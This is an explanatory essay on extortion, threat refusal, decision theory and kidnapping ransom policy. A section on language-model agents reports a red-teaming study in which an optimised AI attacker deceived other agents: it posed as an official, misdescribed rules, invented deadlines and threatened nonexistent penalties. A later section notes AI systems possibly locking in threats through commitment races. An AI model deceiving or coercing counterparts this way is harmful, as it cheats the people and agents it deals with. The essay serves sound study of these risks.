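Generous players lose every match against an extortioner, but they drive extortioners out. Against an extortioner, a generous player earns 1.5 points and another extortioner would earn 1. Against a generous player, a generous player earns 3 and an extortioner would earn 2.5. Generous players therefore have the higher average score however common extortioners are. Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin (2013) found that generous strategies tend to prevail in large evolving populations. *The Art of War*, a paper on strategies with longer memories, reports that some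 zero-determinant strategies were very successful in an earlier tournament that Stewart and Plotkin modelled on Axelrod's.

Adami and Hintze also studied a zero-determinant strategy that fixes the other player's score instead of the ratio. Their example gives any opponent an average of exactly 2. It beats win-stay, lose-shift, against which it averages about 2.45. But users of win-stay, lose-shift get 3 from each other, while users of the zero-determinant strategy get only 2. In Adami and Hintze's equations, win-stay, lose-shift takes over the population from any starting mix. Simulations with 1,024 players gave the same result when the zero-determinant strategy started with 40% or 60% of the population.

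The same strategy can beat a very forgiving, cooperative one that Adami and Hintze call "general cooperator", though only by 2.125 to 2.11. But when they allowed random mutations, populations that began with the zero-determinant strategy evolved towards the forgiving one. Mutated copies usually lose the exact relation between the probabilities that makes the zero-determinant strategy work.

Extortioners can avoid harming each other if they recognise their own kind. Adami and Hintze considered players who cooperate with anyone carrying the same tag and use the score-fixing strategy on everyone else. These players displace unconditional defectors once they make up more than 20% of the population. The threshold rises to 69% if their opponents can also recognise and cooperate with each other. Opponents might learn to copy the tag, so Adami and Hintze expect any advantage from it to be short-lived.

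Extortion may still help cooperation begin. A lone cooperator among defectors gets nothing, but among extortioners with χ = 3 he gets 1.91. Extortioners do as well as defectors among defectors, since both average 1 in the long run, so they could by chance become common enough for cooperators to spread. Christian Hilbe, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund (2013) found that extortioners can help cooperation begin in reasonably large populations but do not last there, though they can persist in very small ones.

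### People facing extortionate programs

People do not always maximise their scores. Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski (2014) had people play repeatedly against extortionate or generous computer programs. The extortionate programs outscored the people they played but earned less than the generous ones, because many people refused to cooperate fully. Refusing reduced these people's own earnings, but it reduced the program's earnings more.

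*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016) reports later experiments in which the extortionate strategy earned more than the generous one if the match was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. Once people had learned how the game worked, they cooperated about as often with either strategy. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them.

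The two results are compatible if people refuse partly in the hope of changing the other player's behaviour. Someone who knows that the other player is a program has less reason to hope for this, and may also feel less resentment. If hope matters more, a human extortioner who could prove that she would never change her strategy should do as well as the program, but if resentment matters more, people might still refuse her.

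### Extortion by promised payment

A threatener can also extort money by promising to pay someone. Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Non-coercive extortion in game theory*. In their example, two players choose at the same time. The row player's payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4, 4 | 8, 6 |
| **Bottom** | 6, 8 | 10, 10 |

Bottom is best for the row player whatever the other does, and Right is best for the column player. With these choices, both get 10, the highest payoff in the table. An outsider then tells the row player to pay him 2. He commits to giving the column player 3 for choosing Left if the row player refuses.

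If she refuses, the column player gets 11 from Left and 10 from Right, so he chooses Left and she gets only 6. If she pays, nothing else changes and she keeps 8. She therefore pays, and the outsider never has to hand over the 3. The outsider could have demanded anything below 4. The promised payment has to be more than 2, the amount the column player would otherwise lose by switching to Left.

Ramírez and colleagues call this non-coercive because the outsider offers a reward instead of a punishment. It is still a threat by the usual definition if the baseline is the game without him. Like Alice, he needs a commitment, and Ramírez and colleagues suggest he could use a smart contract, a program on a public blockchain that makes the payment automatically.

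He can even direct the promise at the person he is extorting. Suppose the column player's payoffs after Top are 6 for Left and 4 for Right, with everything else unchanged. The outsider demands 2 from the row player and promises that, if she refuses, he will give her 3 whenever she plays Top. Top is then always her better choice. The column player knows this and switches to Left, so the row player ends up with 7, including the reward. She would have had 10 without the promise, and she can keep 8 by paying him to withdraw it. *Game Manipulators* (2023) gives an earlier example in which an outsider collects a fee of 3 with a promise of 2.

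Ramírez and colleagues find that, if every ranking of the outcomes is equally likely, 56.25% of two-player games with two choices each are open to extortion in which the reward would go to the player who isn't the target. These are the games with a single stable outcome that already gives at least one player their best result. About 17% are open to extortion in which the target would get the reward. Games in which both players already do well are the most exposed. The prisoner's dilemma is safe from both kinds, because a payment that moved either player away from mutual defection would help the other.

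Ramírez and colleagues assume that everyone is selfish and note that social preferences could change the results. In their first example, altruism in either player helps the row player. If the column player gives her payoff a weight of α, choosing Left lowers his utility by a further 4α, because she loses 4. The outsider must then promise him more than 2 + 4α, so a promise of 3 fails if α is above 1/4. If the row player gives the column player's payoff a weight of α, she gains α by refusing, because he then gets 11 instead of 10. The most the outsider can demand from her therefore falls from 4 to 4 − α. Her refusal benefits the other player here, unlike in a threat against a hostage.

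Economists have usually studied promised payments as a way to make outcomes better for everyone. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026), which deals with situations such as a seller advising a customer, finds that such payments can also make outcomes worse. A player may use a payment to steer the other towards an outcome that is better for the player who pays but worse in total. When both players commit at the same time, the result can be worse than any equilibrium of the original game.

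### Language-model agents and adaptive opponents

Press and Dyson's extortioner keeps to a fixed strategy and profits from a partner who adapts, but an adaptive player can also profit from a fixed one. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) found this when they tested AI agents built on large language models and instructed to maximise their own payoff in four simple economic games.

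Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as the attacker against six target models, including another copy of GPT-5.2. The attacker first played with ordinary instructions. An automated search then varied those instructions, tried the new versions against the target, kept the most profitable ones and varied them again. The search used only the attacker's profit as a guide, with no list of known attacks and no judge to label the conversations. Wang and colleagues then compared the original and improved attackers over 20 matches each.

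In one game, the two agents bargained over 100 units. Each had a cost of 30, so an agreement left a combined surplus of 40, and either agent could guarantee itself a surplus of zero by refusing every offer. The table shows the average surpluses. In the last column, the target played against the improved attacker with extra rules added to its instructions.

| Target model | Attacker before search | Attacker after search | Target after search | Target with added rules |
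|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 | −24.5 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.9 | −17.9 | 1.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.3 | −15.3 | 4.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 | −2.4 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 | −13.1 | 9.3 |

Before the search, the attacker got about half of the surplus. Afterwards, all six targets lost money on average, although they could have avoided any loss by refusing. The figures for GPT-5.2 add up to 26 instead of 40, which suggests that it reached no agreement in about a third of its matches and accepted very bad terms in the rest.

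The attacker also earned more after the search in the other three games, against every target:

- In an auction for an item worth 30 to each bidder, its average surplus was between 4 and 15 before the search and between 17 and 29 afterwards.
- In a trade between a buyer who valued a service at 80 and a seller whose cost was 40, its surplus rose from between 18 and 29 to between 37 and 60. Anything above 40 means that the target traded at a loss.
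- In the last game, a shared project cost 100 and was worth 70 to each player. GPT-OSS-120B paid the whole cost on average, which left it with a loss of 30 and the attacker with a gain of 70.

The attacker mostly used bargaining tactics such as extreme opening offers, false deadlines and invented limits on what it could pay. It also posed as an official, misdescribed the rules and sometimes threatened penalties that did not exist. These results are evidence about gullibility, not altruism, because the targets had no hostage to protect and no instruction to care about the attacker. They also show that an agent's record against fixed opponents can be a poor predictor of its performance against an opponent that searches for its weaknesses.

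Wang and colleagues produced the added rules by giving each target some of its worst matches and asking it to summarise its mistakes in a short list. With this list in its instructions, every target made a positive average surplus in the bargaining game, though still less than half the equal share of 20. These matches were against the same attacker that had produced the examples. They then repeated the search against the improved targets. In early results, most targets resisted the new attacks, but a minority needed further rounds of attack and correction.

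## Committing in advance to refuse threats

A target who cannot retaliate may still be able to make threats against him useless. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit gives an example he calls "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery". A robber breaks into a man's house and orders him to open the safe where he keeps his gold. The robber says he will start shooting the man's children one by one unless he gets the gold within five minutes. The police are at least fifteen minutes away.

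If the father opens the safe, the robber may still kill the whole family, because they could describe his car to the police. If the father ignores the threat, the robber may well shoot one child to show that he means it. So the father takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He reels about the room, saying that he loves his children and so the robber should please kill them. When the robber tortures him, the father begs him to go on. The robber now has no way to get the safe opened, so he can only flee. He also has less reason to kill the father, who is in no state to write down the car's number.

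Parfit concludes that it is rational for the father to make himself irrational, although what he does under the drug is still irrational. He uses the case to reject the principle that acting on a motive cannot be irrational if it is rational to acquire the motive and would be irrational to get rid of it.

The drug works because the robber can see its effect and has not yet committed himself to shooting. As Schelling warned, obstinacy does not help against a threatener who has already committed himself. The father also gives up little by making payment impossible, because paying would probably not have saved his family.

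### The argument for becoming a known refuser

The general argument needs no drug:

1. People make threats because they expect to gain from them.
2. A threat against someone who is certain to refuse gains nothing, and carrying it out costs the threatener something.
3. A threatener who knows that a target will refuse therefore leaves him alone, along with everyone he cares about.
4. So anyone who cares about possible hostages should become a known refuser before a threat arrives.

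The third step is rarely true without exception, so the target has to weigh the threats he prevents against those that come anyway. Let e be the number of threats he receives as a known refuser for every threat he would receive if he always paid. In the earlier notation, each threat costs a payer D, the amount demanded, and costs a refuser αH, his concern for the hostage's loss. Refusing is then the better policy if

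e < D/(αH).

When the demand is fixed, refusal is harder to justify the more the target cares. Suppose D is 40 and H is 100. A target with an α of 0.5 should refuse if doing so prevents more than 20% of the threats against him. That threshold rises to 50% at an α of 0.8 and 60% at an α of 1.

This changes if the threatener knows α and demands nearly αH. Refusing then costs the target hardly more than paying, so even a slight reduction in threats makes committing to refuse worthwhile. It may not be worthwhile for the hostages. If the threatener keeps his word, they escape the threatened harm when the target pays, but suffer it whenever a threat is made despite the commitment. They benefit only when the commitment prevents a threat that would have hurt them even if the target had paid, as a kidnapping would.

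The argument also depends on threateners knowing about the policy. If none do, e is 1 and the refuser lets hostages suffer without deterring any threats.

### Mechanical blackmail

When someone makes a threat despite the policy, refusing can no longer prevent the threat, and a target who cares about the hostage would rather give in. Decision theorists disagree about whether giving in is then rational.

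*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) summarises *causal decision theory* as "Choose the action with the best causal effect." Followers of *evidential decision theory* choose the act that would be the best news, counting what the act is a sign of as well as what it causes. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose a third theory, in which an agent asks what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different answer. A different answer would change the act and anything else that depends on the same procedure, such as an accurate prediction of the act.

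They illustrate the difference with a case called mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and her target $1 million each if it became public. She has written a program that will publish it unless the target sends her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she cannot stop the program once it is running. She predicts the target perfectly and starts the program only if she expects payment. The target now receives a letter demanding the $1,000.

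Followers of causal decision theory pay, because the program is already running and losing $1,000 is better than losing $1 million. Followers of evidential decision theory pay too. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she knows it is safe to blackmail them. Followers of functional decision theory compare how events would unfold from the start under each choice. If their decision procedure leads them to pay, they get the letter and lose $1,000. They refuse, because if their procedure leads them to refuse, the blackmailer foresees this and never starts the program or sends the letter.

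Now suppose the blackmailer sometimes expects payment from someone who will refuse. If she makes this mistake 0.09% of the time, a refuser loses $900 on average and a payer loses $1,000. The follower of functional decision theory refuses, even with the letter in her hand and knowing that this particular prediction was wrong. She pays if the error rate is above 0.1%. (Yudkowsky and Soares say that she pays at 0.011%, but refusing would then cost her only $110 on average, so they presumably meant 0.11%.)

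The error rate here is e from the earlier condition, and the target is also the hostage. If the $1 million loss fell instead on a stranger to whom she gave a weight of 0.1, she would refuse at any error rate below 1%. The more weight she gave the stranger, the more accurate the blackmailer would have to be for refusing to make sense.

Evidential decision theory has a weakness of its own, which Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate with a case they credit to Soares and Benja Fallenstein. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would do $1 million in damage. An honest and perfect predictor who knows whether the rumour is true sends her a letter asking for $1,000. He sends it only if there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not. Once she has the letter, paying is evidence that the house has no termites, so a follower of evidential decision theory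 pays. But paying has no effect on whether there are termites. Her willingness to pay only lets the predictor collect $1,000 from her whenever there are none. Followers of the other two theories refuse. In an earlier version in Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), the victim is an artificial agent that trades shares.

### Is refusing rational, or only being a refuser?

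In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains why Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, which he had refereed for a journal, did not convince him. He imagines someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once. The blackmailer predicts people extremely reliably but not infallibly, and the target knows that he will never face anything like this again. Schwarz thinks the target would be insane not to pay. People who refuse are seldom blackmailed, but Schwarz considers this irrelevant because the target already has been.

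The example is a weaker objection to functional decision theory than it seems, because the demand is so small. If ruin is as bad as losing $1 million, a follower of the theory refuses to pay $1 only if the blackmailer's error rate is below one in a million. At any higher rate, she pays, as Schwarz recommends. The disagreement remains when the error rate is below that threshold, and Schwarz grants that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

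William MacAskill presses the same point in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He proposes that someone who knows for certain what each option will bring should choose the best one. In his example, a person must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn him to death if he takes that box, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, who errs only once in a trillion trillion times, put the bomb there because she expected him to choose the right box. Functional decision theory recommends the left box even though he can see the bomb, because if his decision procedure had led him to choose left, there would almost certainly have been no bomb.

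Both sides can claim to do better because they count different people. Those who pay lose less among people who received the blackmail letter, but refusers lose less among everyone a blackmailer might have chosen, because so few refusers get a letter. MacAskill complains that Yudkowsky and Soares do not make clear whether they are assessing acts, agents or procedures. Parfit's treatment of the father keeps these apart by allowing the disposition to be rational and the act irrational. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a later forum post, describes the two sides as at an impasse over their intuitions and, as its title indicates, proposes to treat the dispute as one about commitment.

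Another of MacAskill's objections matters more for people who face ordinary threats. Someone can predict a choice without reproducing the reasoning behind it, for instance by knowing that Scots usually choose one way and the English another. MacAskill argues that functional decision theory would most naturally treat such a prediction as a mere correlation and give the same advice as causal decision theory. On this reading, if a kidnapper picks a tourist because her compatriots usually pay, she would pay too if she followed functional decision theory.

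Causal decision theory allows a target to prepare for threats. Even Yudkowsky and Soares say that its followers would pay for the chance to bind themselves to refuse. A target who can bind himself before the threatener chooses a victim has good reason to do so on either theory, and he does not need to decide which theory is right.

### Making refusal the better choice

Merely resolving to refuse threats is a weak way to bind oneself. Pruss (2015), in *Blackmail, promises and self-punishment*, points out that an agent who can adopt a policy of refusing can also drop it once someone has blackmailed him. He suggests a power to lower the value of any outcome to oneself but never raise it. A promise not to pay lowers the value of paying if breaking the promise makes the agent's life worse. A robot programmed to give him a painful shock if he paid would do the same.

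Suppose α is 0.8 and H is 100, so that the target loses 80 by refusing, and he attaches a penalty of 80 to paying. He would now lose 120 by meeting a demand for 40, so he refuses. He could make himself pay by attaching a penalty of 50 to refusing as well, which would raise his loss from refusing to 130. But he would then lose 120 instead of 80, so he has no reason to add the second penalty.

To make the target refuse every demand, the penalty must be at least αH, his whole concern for the hostage. With a smaller penalty, he still pays if the demand is small enough. For example, with a penalty of 50, he refuses a demand for 40 but pays anything below 30.

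An agent's pride can take the place of the penalty in making it refuse threats. Schwarz suggests that someone building an agent to resist blackmail could keep causal decision theory and change what the agent cares about. In his example, Donald would rather see his secret come out and take his blackmailer down with him than give in to her. But the threat is against Donald himself. If it were against someone else, his pride would have to outweigh his concern for that person, and the father in Parfit's example would have to mind giving in as much as he minded losing his children. Schwarz also says that he would build his agent to care about what happens to others, and such an agent needs more pride than a selfish one to refuse a threat against a third party.

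### Refusing some of the time

A target can make threats unprofitable without refusing all of them. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money, and both sides get nothing if the responder refuses. Suppose the sum is $10 and the responder thinks $5 each is fair. If the proposer demands $6 and the responder accepts with probability p, the proposer gets 6p dollars on average. This is less than $5 as long as p is below 5/6, so the proposer does better to ask for $5, which the responder always accepts. The same is true of any demand for x dollars, where x is more than 5, if the responder accepts it with a probability below 5/x.

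| Proposer demands | Responder accepts slightly less than | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|
| $5 or less | always accepts | at least $5.00 |
| $6 | 83% of the time | $3.33 |
| $7 | 71% of the time | $2.14 |
| $8 | 63% of the time | $1.25 |
| $9 | 56% of the time | $0.56 |

A responder who refused every demand above $5 would get nothing in the last four rows. Random refusal also allows for honest disagreement, since a proposer who sincerely believes she deserves $6 still reaches agreement about five times in six.

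The rule fails if the proposer can make a second offer. She could demand $9 and, if he refused, ask for $5. She would then average 9 × 5/9 + 5 × 4/9, or about $7.22. The responder could prevent this by refusing to negotiate after a first refusal, but he would lose some good agreements, for example with a proposer who had honestly misjudged what the deal was worth to him.

With a threat, the threatener's alternative is to do nothing and earn nothing. Suppose he demands D, always carries out the threat if refused, and loses c when he does. If the target gives in with probability p, the threatener earns

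pD − (1 − p)c

on average. This is negative if p is below c/(D + c). With D at 40 and c at 20, the target can give in just under a third of the time. A demand for 80 lowers the limit to a fifth, and a demand for 20 raises it to a half, so the threatener cannot escape the rule by asking for more or less.

If each threat also costs 10 to prepare, the limit on how often the target can give in to a demand of 40 rises from a third of the time to half. The limit falls if the threatener sometimes backs down, because refusals then cost him less. Without the preparation cost, it drops to a fifth if he carries out only half his threats, and to zero if carrying them out costs him nothing.

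The target must therefore know something about the threatener's costs. If he thinks c is 20 when it is really 10, and gives in to a third of threats, the threatener gains an average of 6.7 per threat. Someone who always refuses doesn't need this information. He also leaves a wider margin for error, because when c is 20, a threatener who goes ahead anyway loses 20 each time instead of roughly breaking even.

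If a threat arrives despite the policy, the target's refusals lead the threatener to harm the hostage about two times in three, or every time if the target always refuses. Always paying would have spared the hostage, provided the threatener kept his word. The target with an α of 0.8 loses about 67 on average for each such threat, compared with 40 if he had paid and 80 if he had refused for certain.

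A target who randomises still needs a commitment. If the father rolled a die and the result meant he should refuse, he would still want to open the safe. A threatener who doubts that the target will follow the result has no more reason to hold back than if the target had no policy.

### Threateners can commit too

The argument for refusal assumes that the threatener adapts to the target's policy. But the threatener could instead commit to threatening everyone and punishing every refusal, regardless of the target's policy. The table shows the payoffs, with the target's first, for D = 40, c = 20, H = 100 and α = 0.8.

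| | Threatens only people who would pay | Threatens everyone |
|---|---|---|
| **Target refuses** | 0, 0 | −80, −20 |
| **Target pays** | −40, 40 | −40, 40 |

This game has two equilibria. In one, the target refuses and the threatener leaves him alone. In the other, the threatener threatens everyone and the target gives in. Each side wants to fix its policy before the other decides, and the argument for refusal doesn't show that the target will do so first.

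The target has a slight advantage over the threatener. The threatener earns 40 from a payer whether or not he is selective, but loses 20 on each refuser he threatens. Threatening everyone therefore helps him only if it persuades someone to pay who would otherwise have refused, so the target has to learn of the policy in time. If he makes the policy known to a whole population and more than two-thirds of them still refuse, he loses money. Even so, a threatener who commits himself early and conspicuously, against people who have made no preparations, can still expect them to pay.

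Daniel Kokotajlo's *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019) describes what may happen if both sides reason like this. It considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and do not care, for example, whether their options result from someone's past malice. Such an agent has a reason to yield if it learns that the other side has committed, so each side wants to commit as soon as possible, even before it has thought carefully or found out what the other is doing. If both do this, they may end up in the top right of the table, where the target loses 80, the threatener loses 20 and the hostage suffers the full harm.

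Kokotajlo raises the problem because developers might build a very capable AI system and let it modify itself before anyone has thought the problem through. The Center on Long-Term Risk likewise warns in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that AI systems able to make credible commitments could lock in incompatible demands, for instance by deploying subagents with fixed instructions that others can inspect. The same ability could help them cooperate, because each could commit to cooperate only if the other had made the same commitment.

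An agent that cared about past malice could refuse to pay anyone who had created a danger in order to demand money. It would then have no reason to yield to whoever committed first, but a threatener who had committed without checking whether the agent would refuse could still carry out the threat. Surrogate goals, which redirect a threat towards something harmless, are meant to reduce the harm in such cases.

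### Games that commitments cannot change

In *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) study irrevocable commitments that can depend on what others have committed to. Smart contracts make such commitments possible because everyone can read them and their makers cannot stop them.

In Landis and Schwartzbach's simplest example, one player has a coin and can keep it or hand it over. The other player can then trigger nuclear annihilation. As with Alice's button, the second player can use this threat to get the coin only if she can commit herself to carrying it out. But if the first player irrevocably commits himself to keeping the coin before she does anything, she gains nothing from the threat. Landis and Schwartzbach find that committing first is generally an advantage.

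A threatener can also threaten to punish a target for adopting a refusal policy. A new British prime minister writes secret letters telling submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. Landis and Schwartzbach imagine an enemy who can read the letters and has already ordered its own submarines to strike if the letters call for retaliation. An order to retaliate would then bring on the attack it was meant to deter, and an order not to retaliate would leave Britain open to attack. A target who plans to commit to refusing threats could face the same problem if a threatener had already committed to punishing him for it.

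Landis and Schwartzbach call a game *Stackelberg resilient* if its equilibrium payoffs stay the same when players can make such commitments, in any order. For example, a game is resilient if its equilibrium is already every player's favourite outcome. In a resilient game, no player needs a policy of refusing the others' threats, but an outsider may still be able to interfere, as in extortion by promised payment.

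Resilience can depend on small design details. Landis and Schwartzbach compare two escrow schemes, which hold a buyer's payment until a sale is complete. One is resilient, but in the other the seller can use a commitment to force the buyer to dispute the delivery of something he received, which costs the buyer his deposit. Good design can therefore remove some opportunities for extortion without anyone having to refuse a threat.

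Finding out whether a game is resilient is harder. Landis and Schwartzbach prove that no efficient method exists for games in general unless some widely believed conjectures in computer science are false, though one exists for games between two players who can see each other's moves. They also prove that a game that is resilient when a certain number of players can commit is still resilient when fewer can. In their model, players commit in a fixed order and each sees the earlier commitments, so the model does not cover two players who make conflicting commitments at the same time.

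### Telling a threat from a bargain

Someone who refuses all threats must be able to recognise them, and a refuser who mistakes every hard bargain for a threat will lose a lot of useful trade. Recognising threats is difficult, according to the forum post *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, because whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on the baseline. By the time the target has to decide, the baseline is no longer a possible outcome, so he cannot use the remaining payoffs to tell which kind of proposal he faces. The post suggests that people who say "don't respond to blackmail" rely mostly on intuition to identify it. Nozick's two baselines give the target a default for comparison, but they can lead to different answers.

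One test that readers of the post proposed for telling threats from trades was to ask what the other person would have done if he had thought that the target could not respond to incentives. Suppose a passer-by offers to pull a drowning child out of a pond for $1,000. He is making a threat if he would otherwise have saved the child for nothing, and offering a trade if he would have walked on. The reader who proposed this test warned that it gives people a reason to make themselves cruel, so that they would do the harm anyway and their threats would pass for offers.

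Another reader suggested asking whether the target would want the other person to approach them or somebody else. People want a trader to come to them and a threatener to go elsewhere. This test fits the purpose of a refusal policy, which is to discourage some approaches and not others. But it can give a different answer about the pond. If nobody else is near, the child's mother is glad that the passer-by came, even if he would have helped for free had he not noticed that she could pay.

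Schelling's distinction between threats and warnings settles some cases. A lender who says she will repossess a house if the owner stops paying is giving a warning, because she would do it to recover her money even if no other borrower ever heard about it. An owner who refuses to pay because he never gives in to threats will lose his house.

### Threateners who would act anyway

Refusal does not discourage some threateners. They may enjoy the harm, want the publicity, not know the target's policy, or have committed themselves without checking it. All of them add to e in the condition for refusing, e < D/(αH). If such threateners make half of the threats a payer would receive, e is at least 0.5, and the target with an α of 0.8 who faces demands for 40 gains nothing by refusing, even if he deters everyone else.

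By this standard, refusal is hardest to justify when a small demand is backed by a threat of great harm. If a kidnapper demands 1 and the target values avoiding harm to the hostage at 80, refusing is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 98.75% of such threats. If the demand is 60, it needs to prevent only a little over 25% of them.

A target might try to refuse only the threateners whom refusal can deter, and pay the rest. This would save some hostages, but it would also reward threateners for being, or seeming, impossible to deter. A target with this policy would both believe and pay Ellsberg's threatener who pretends to be mad. The target can safely pay only people who could not have become undeterrable in order to get paid, and he may have only a few minutes to decide whether a threatener is one of them. Only the record of actual kidnappings can show how many kidnappers consider a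 refusal policy at all.

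## Do refusals to pay ransom prevent kidnapping?

The United States has refused to make concessions to terrorist kidnappers since March 1973, when the Palestinian group Black September took two American diplomats hostage in Khartoum. The kidnappers demanded, among other things, the release of the man who had shot Senator Robert Kennedy. President Nixon said at a press conference that the government would not give in to blackmail. The kidnappers heard this on the news, and within hours they killed both Americans and a Belgian official. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, traces the policy to Nixon's statement and says the government had not reviewed the alternatives beforehand.

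Officials have since defended the policy mainly as a deterrent. In 2012 David Cohen, then the US under secretary for terrorism and financial intelligence, said kidnappers looking for ransoms seemed to avoid Americans and Britons because they knew neither government would pay.

### When a pledge should deter kidnappers

Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, used a simple game to ask when a government should commit to refusing. Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism & game theory*, describe the order of moves. The government first decides how much to spend on protection, which determines how often attempts to seize hostages fail. The terrorists then decide whether to try. If they take hostages, the government either gives in or refuses.

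Some invented numbers show how the pledge is supposed to work. Suppose attempts fail 40% of the time, and a failure costs the terrorists 10. If they take a hostage, they gain 40 from a concession and lose 5 if the government refuses. If it gives in with probability p, an attempt is worth

0.6 × [40p − 5(1 − p)] − 0.4 × 10.

This is positive only when p is above about 26%, so these terrorists would not target a government that is sure to refuse.

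Now suppose the kidnappers also want publicity, so that holding a hostage is worth 10 to them even if the government refuses to pay. If they fully believe the pledge, so that p is zero, an attempt is still worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2, and they go ahead. The government can then deter them only by spending enough on protection to make more than half of all attempts fail.

The pledge can also fail because the government would break it. When the government makes the pledge, it doesn't know whom the terrorists will seize, and some hostages matter so much to it that refusing would be worse than giving in. If it would give in for three hostages in ten, the chance of a concession, p, is 30%, and even the terrorists who care only about concessions will make an attempt. Their chance is higher if they can choose important victims.

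Sandler and Arce give two examples of governments that wavered. The Reagan administration traded arms for hostages in 1985 and 1986, and Israel was prepared to exchange prisoners for schoolchildren whom terrorists had seized at Maalot in 1974. A constitutional amendment or a heavy penalty for giving in might make a government keep its promise to refuse. Lapan and Sandler also studied how a concession damages a government's reputation. That damage gives the government a reason to refuse even when a hostage is very valuable.

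### Kidnappings that followed concessions

*Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) tested whether concessions led to more kidnappings between 1978 and 2013. It used a Bayesian Poisson changepoint model, which assumes that kidnappings occur at an underlying rate that can jump at dates estimated from the data. The model was applied to three groups of countries: the United States and the United Kingdom, the rest of the European Union, and ten countries that reportedly pay ransoms. Eight of those ten are also in the European Union, so the groups overlap.

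Jenkins reports how often kidnappers won concessions in the cases that Brandt and colleagues studied.

| Hostages' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| Rest of the European Union | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

For 2001–2013, Brandt and colleagues estimate that kidnappers' successes led to between 64% and 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. For the whole period, the range is 26% to 57%. They estimate that the United States and the United Kingdom would have seen the 87% increase if they had not kept to their policies, but Americans and Britons did not become noticeably safer.

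The table also shows that "paying" and "refusing" governments differ less than their reputations suggest. The ten countries that reportedly pay made recorded concessions in fewer than a quarter of cases. The estimates therefore compare governments that give in fairly often with those that do so less often, so a strict refusal policy might have a larger effect.

Some older cases fit this account. In September 1969 Brazil released 15 prisoners in return for the kidnapped American ambassador. Guerrillas then seized the Japanese consul general, the German ambassador and the Swiss ambassador within sixteen months, and the number of prisoners released rose to 40 for the German and 70 for the Swiss. In Argentina the government refused concessions, so guerrillas began to kidnap corporate executives instead. Their ransom demands grew from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Uruguay's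 guerrillas needed about 30 bank robberies to raise a million dollars, which Argentina's could get from one kidnapping.

According to *The Price of a Life*, a chapter on kidnapping insurance, very large ransoms can set off further kidnappings and still larger demands. Insurers try to prevent this without refusing to pay. Kidnappers release a hostage only when they think they have extracted all the money available, so professional negotiators try to convince them that the family or employer has run out. In effect, the family or employer pays while hiding how much more it would have paid.

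Jenkins thinks there is stronger evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping than that refusal deters it, though he admits that this judgment is tentative. The two claims are nearly equivalent, since both imply that paying leads to more kidnappings than refusing does. The evidence for them can still differ, because researchers can count the kidnappings that follow a ransom but not the ones that a refusal prevents.

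JISS, an Israeli think tank, likewise argues that Israel's conduct in past hostage crises has encouraged its enemies to see abduction as a way to pressure it. Over the years, Israel has released thousands of prisoners in exchange for far fewer hostages. But its enemies had many other reasons to attack it, and its history alone cannot show how many abductions they would have attempted if it had always refused such exchanges.

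### Whom kidnappers take

Americans are often kidnapped even though the United States refuses to pay ransom. Jenkins cites the University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database, which lists kidnappings of 356 Americans between 1970 and 2016, compared with 149 cases involving Britons, 143 involving French citizens and 108 involving Germans. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) covers 1,185 Western hostages taken by terrorists, militants and pirates since 2001, of whom 225 were American, 148 Italian, 143 French and 137 British. It concludes that there is no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens who are kidnapped.

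These totals do not show that refusal fails, because they do not adjust for how many people from each country were living or travelling within kidnappers' reach. Americans may top both lists because more of them are abroad, or because terrorists have more reasons to target them.

One figure in New America's data looks like evidence of deterrence. Only eight of the 130 Westerners taken by al-Qaeda and its affiliates were American, or 6%, while Americans made up 19% of the hostages in the whole database. Al-Qaeda's affiliates in North Africa and Yemen relied heavily on ransoms, so they had good reason to prefer Europeans. But Jenkins points out that some of these kidnappers worked in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find.

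Many kidnappers take whoever is available. In a 2015 study for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, which Jenkins summarises, Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton found little sign that jihadist groups chose victims by nationality. In some countries, criminal gangs seize anyone they can and sell the hostages to terrorists.

Opportunistic kidnapping makes it hard to test deterrence by comparing nationalities. If a gang doesn't know its victims' nationalities until it has caught them, it can only expect an average ransom. A French ransom raises that average and makes the gang more willing to seize the next foreigner, who may be American. Ransoms could then cause many kidnappings without making the French more likely to be taken than Americans. Loertscher and Milton acknowledge that ransoms may help terrorist groups expand. On this account, a government that is alone in refusing to pay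 gives its citizens little protection, because the ransoms others pay still put them at risk.

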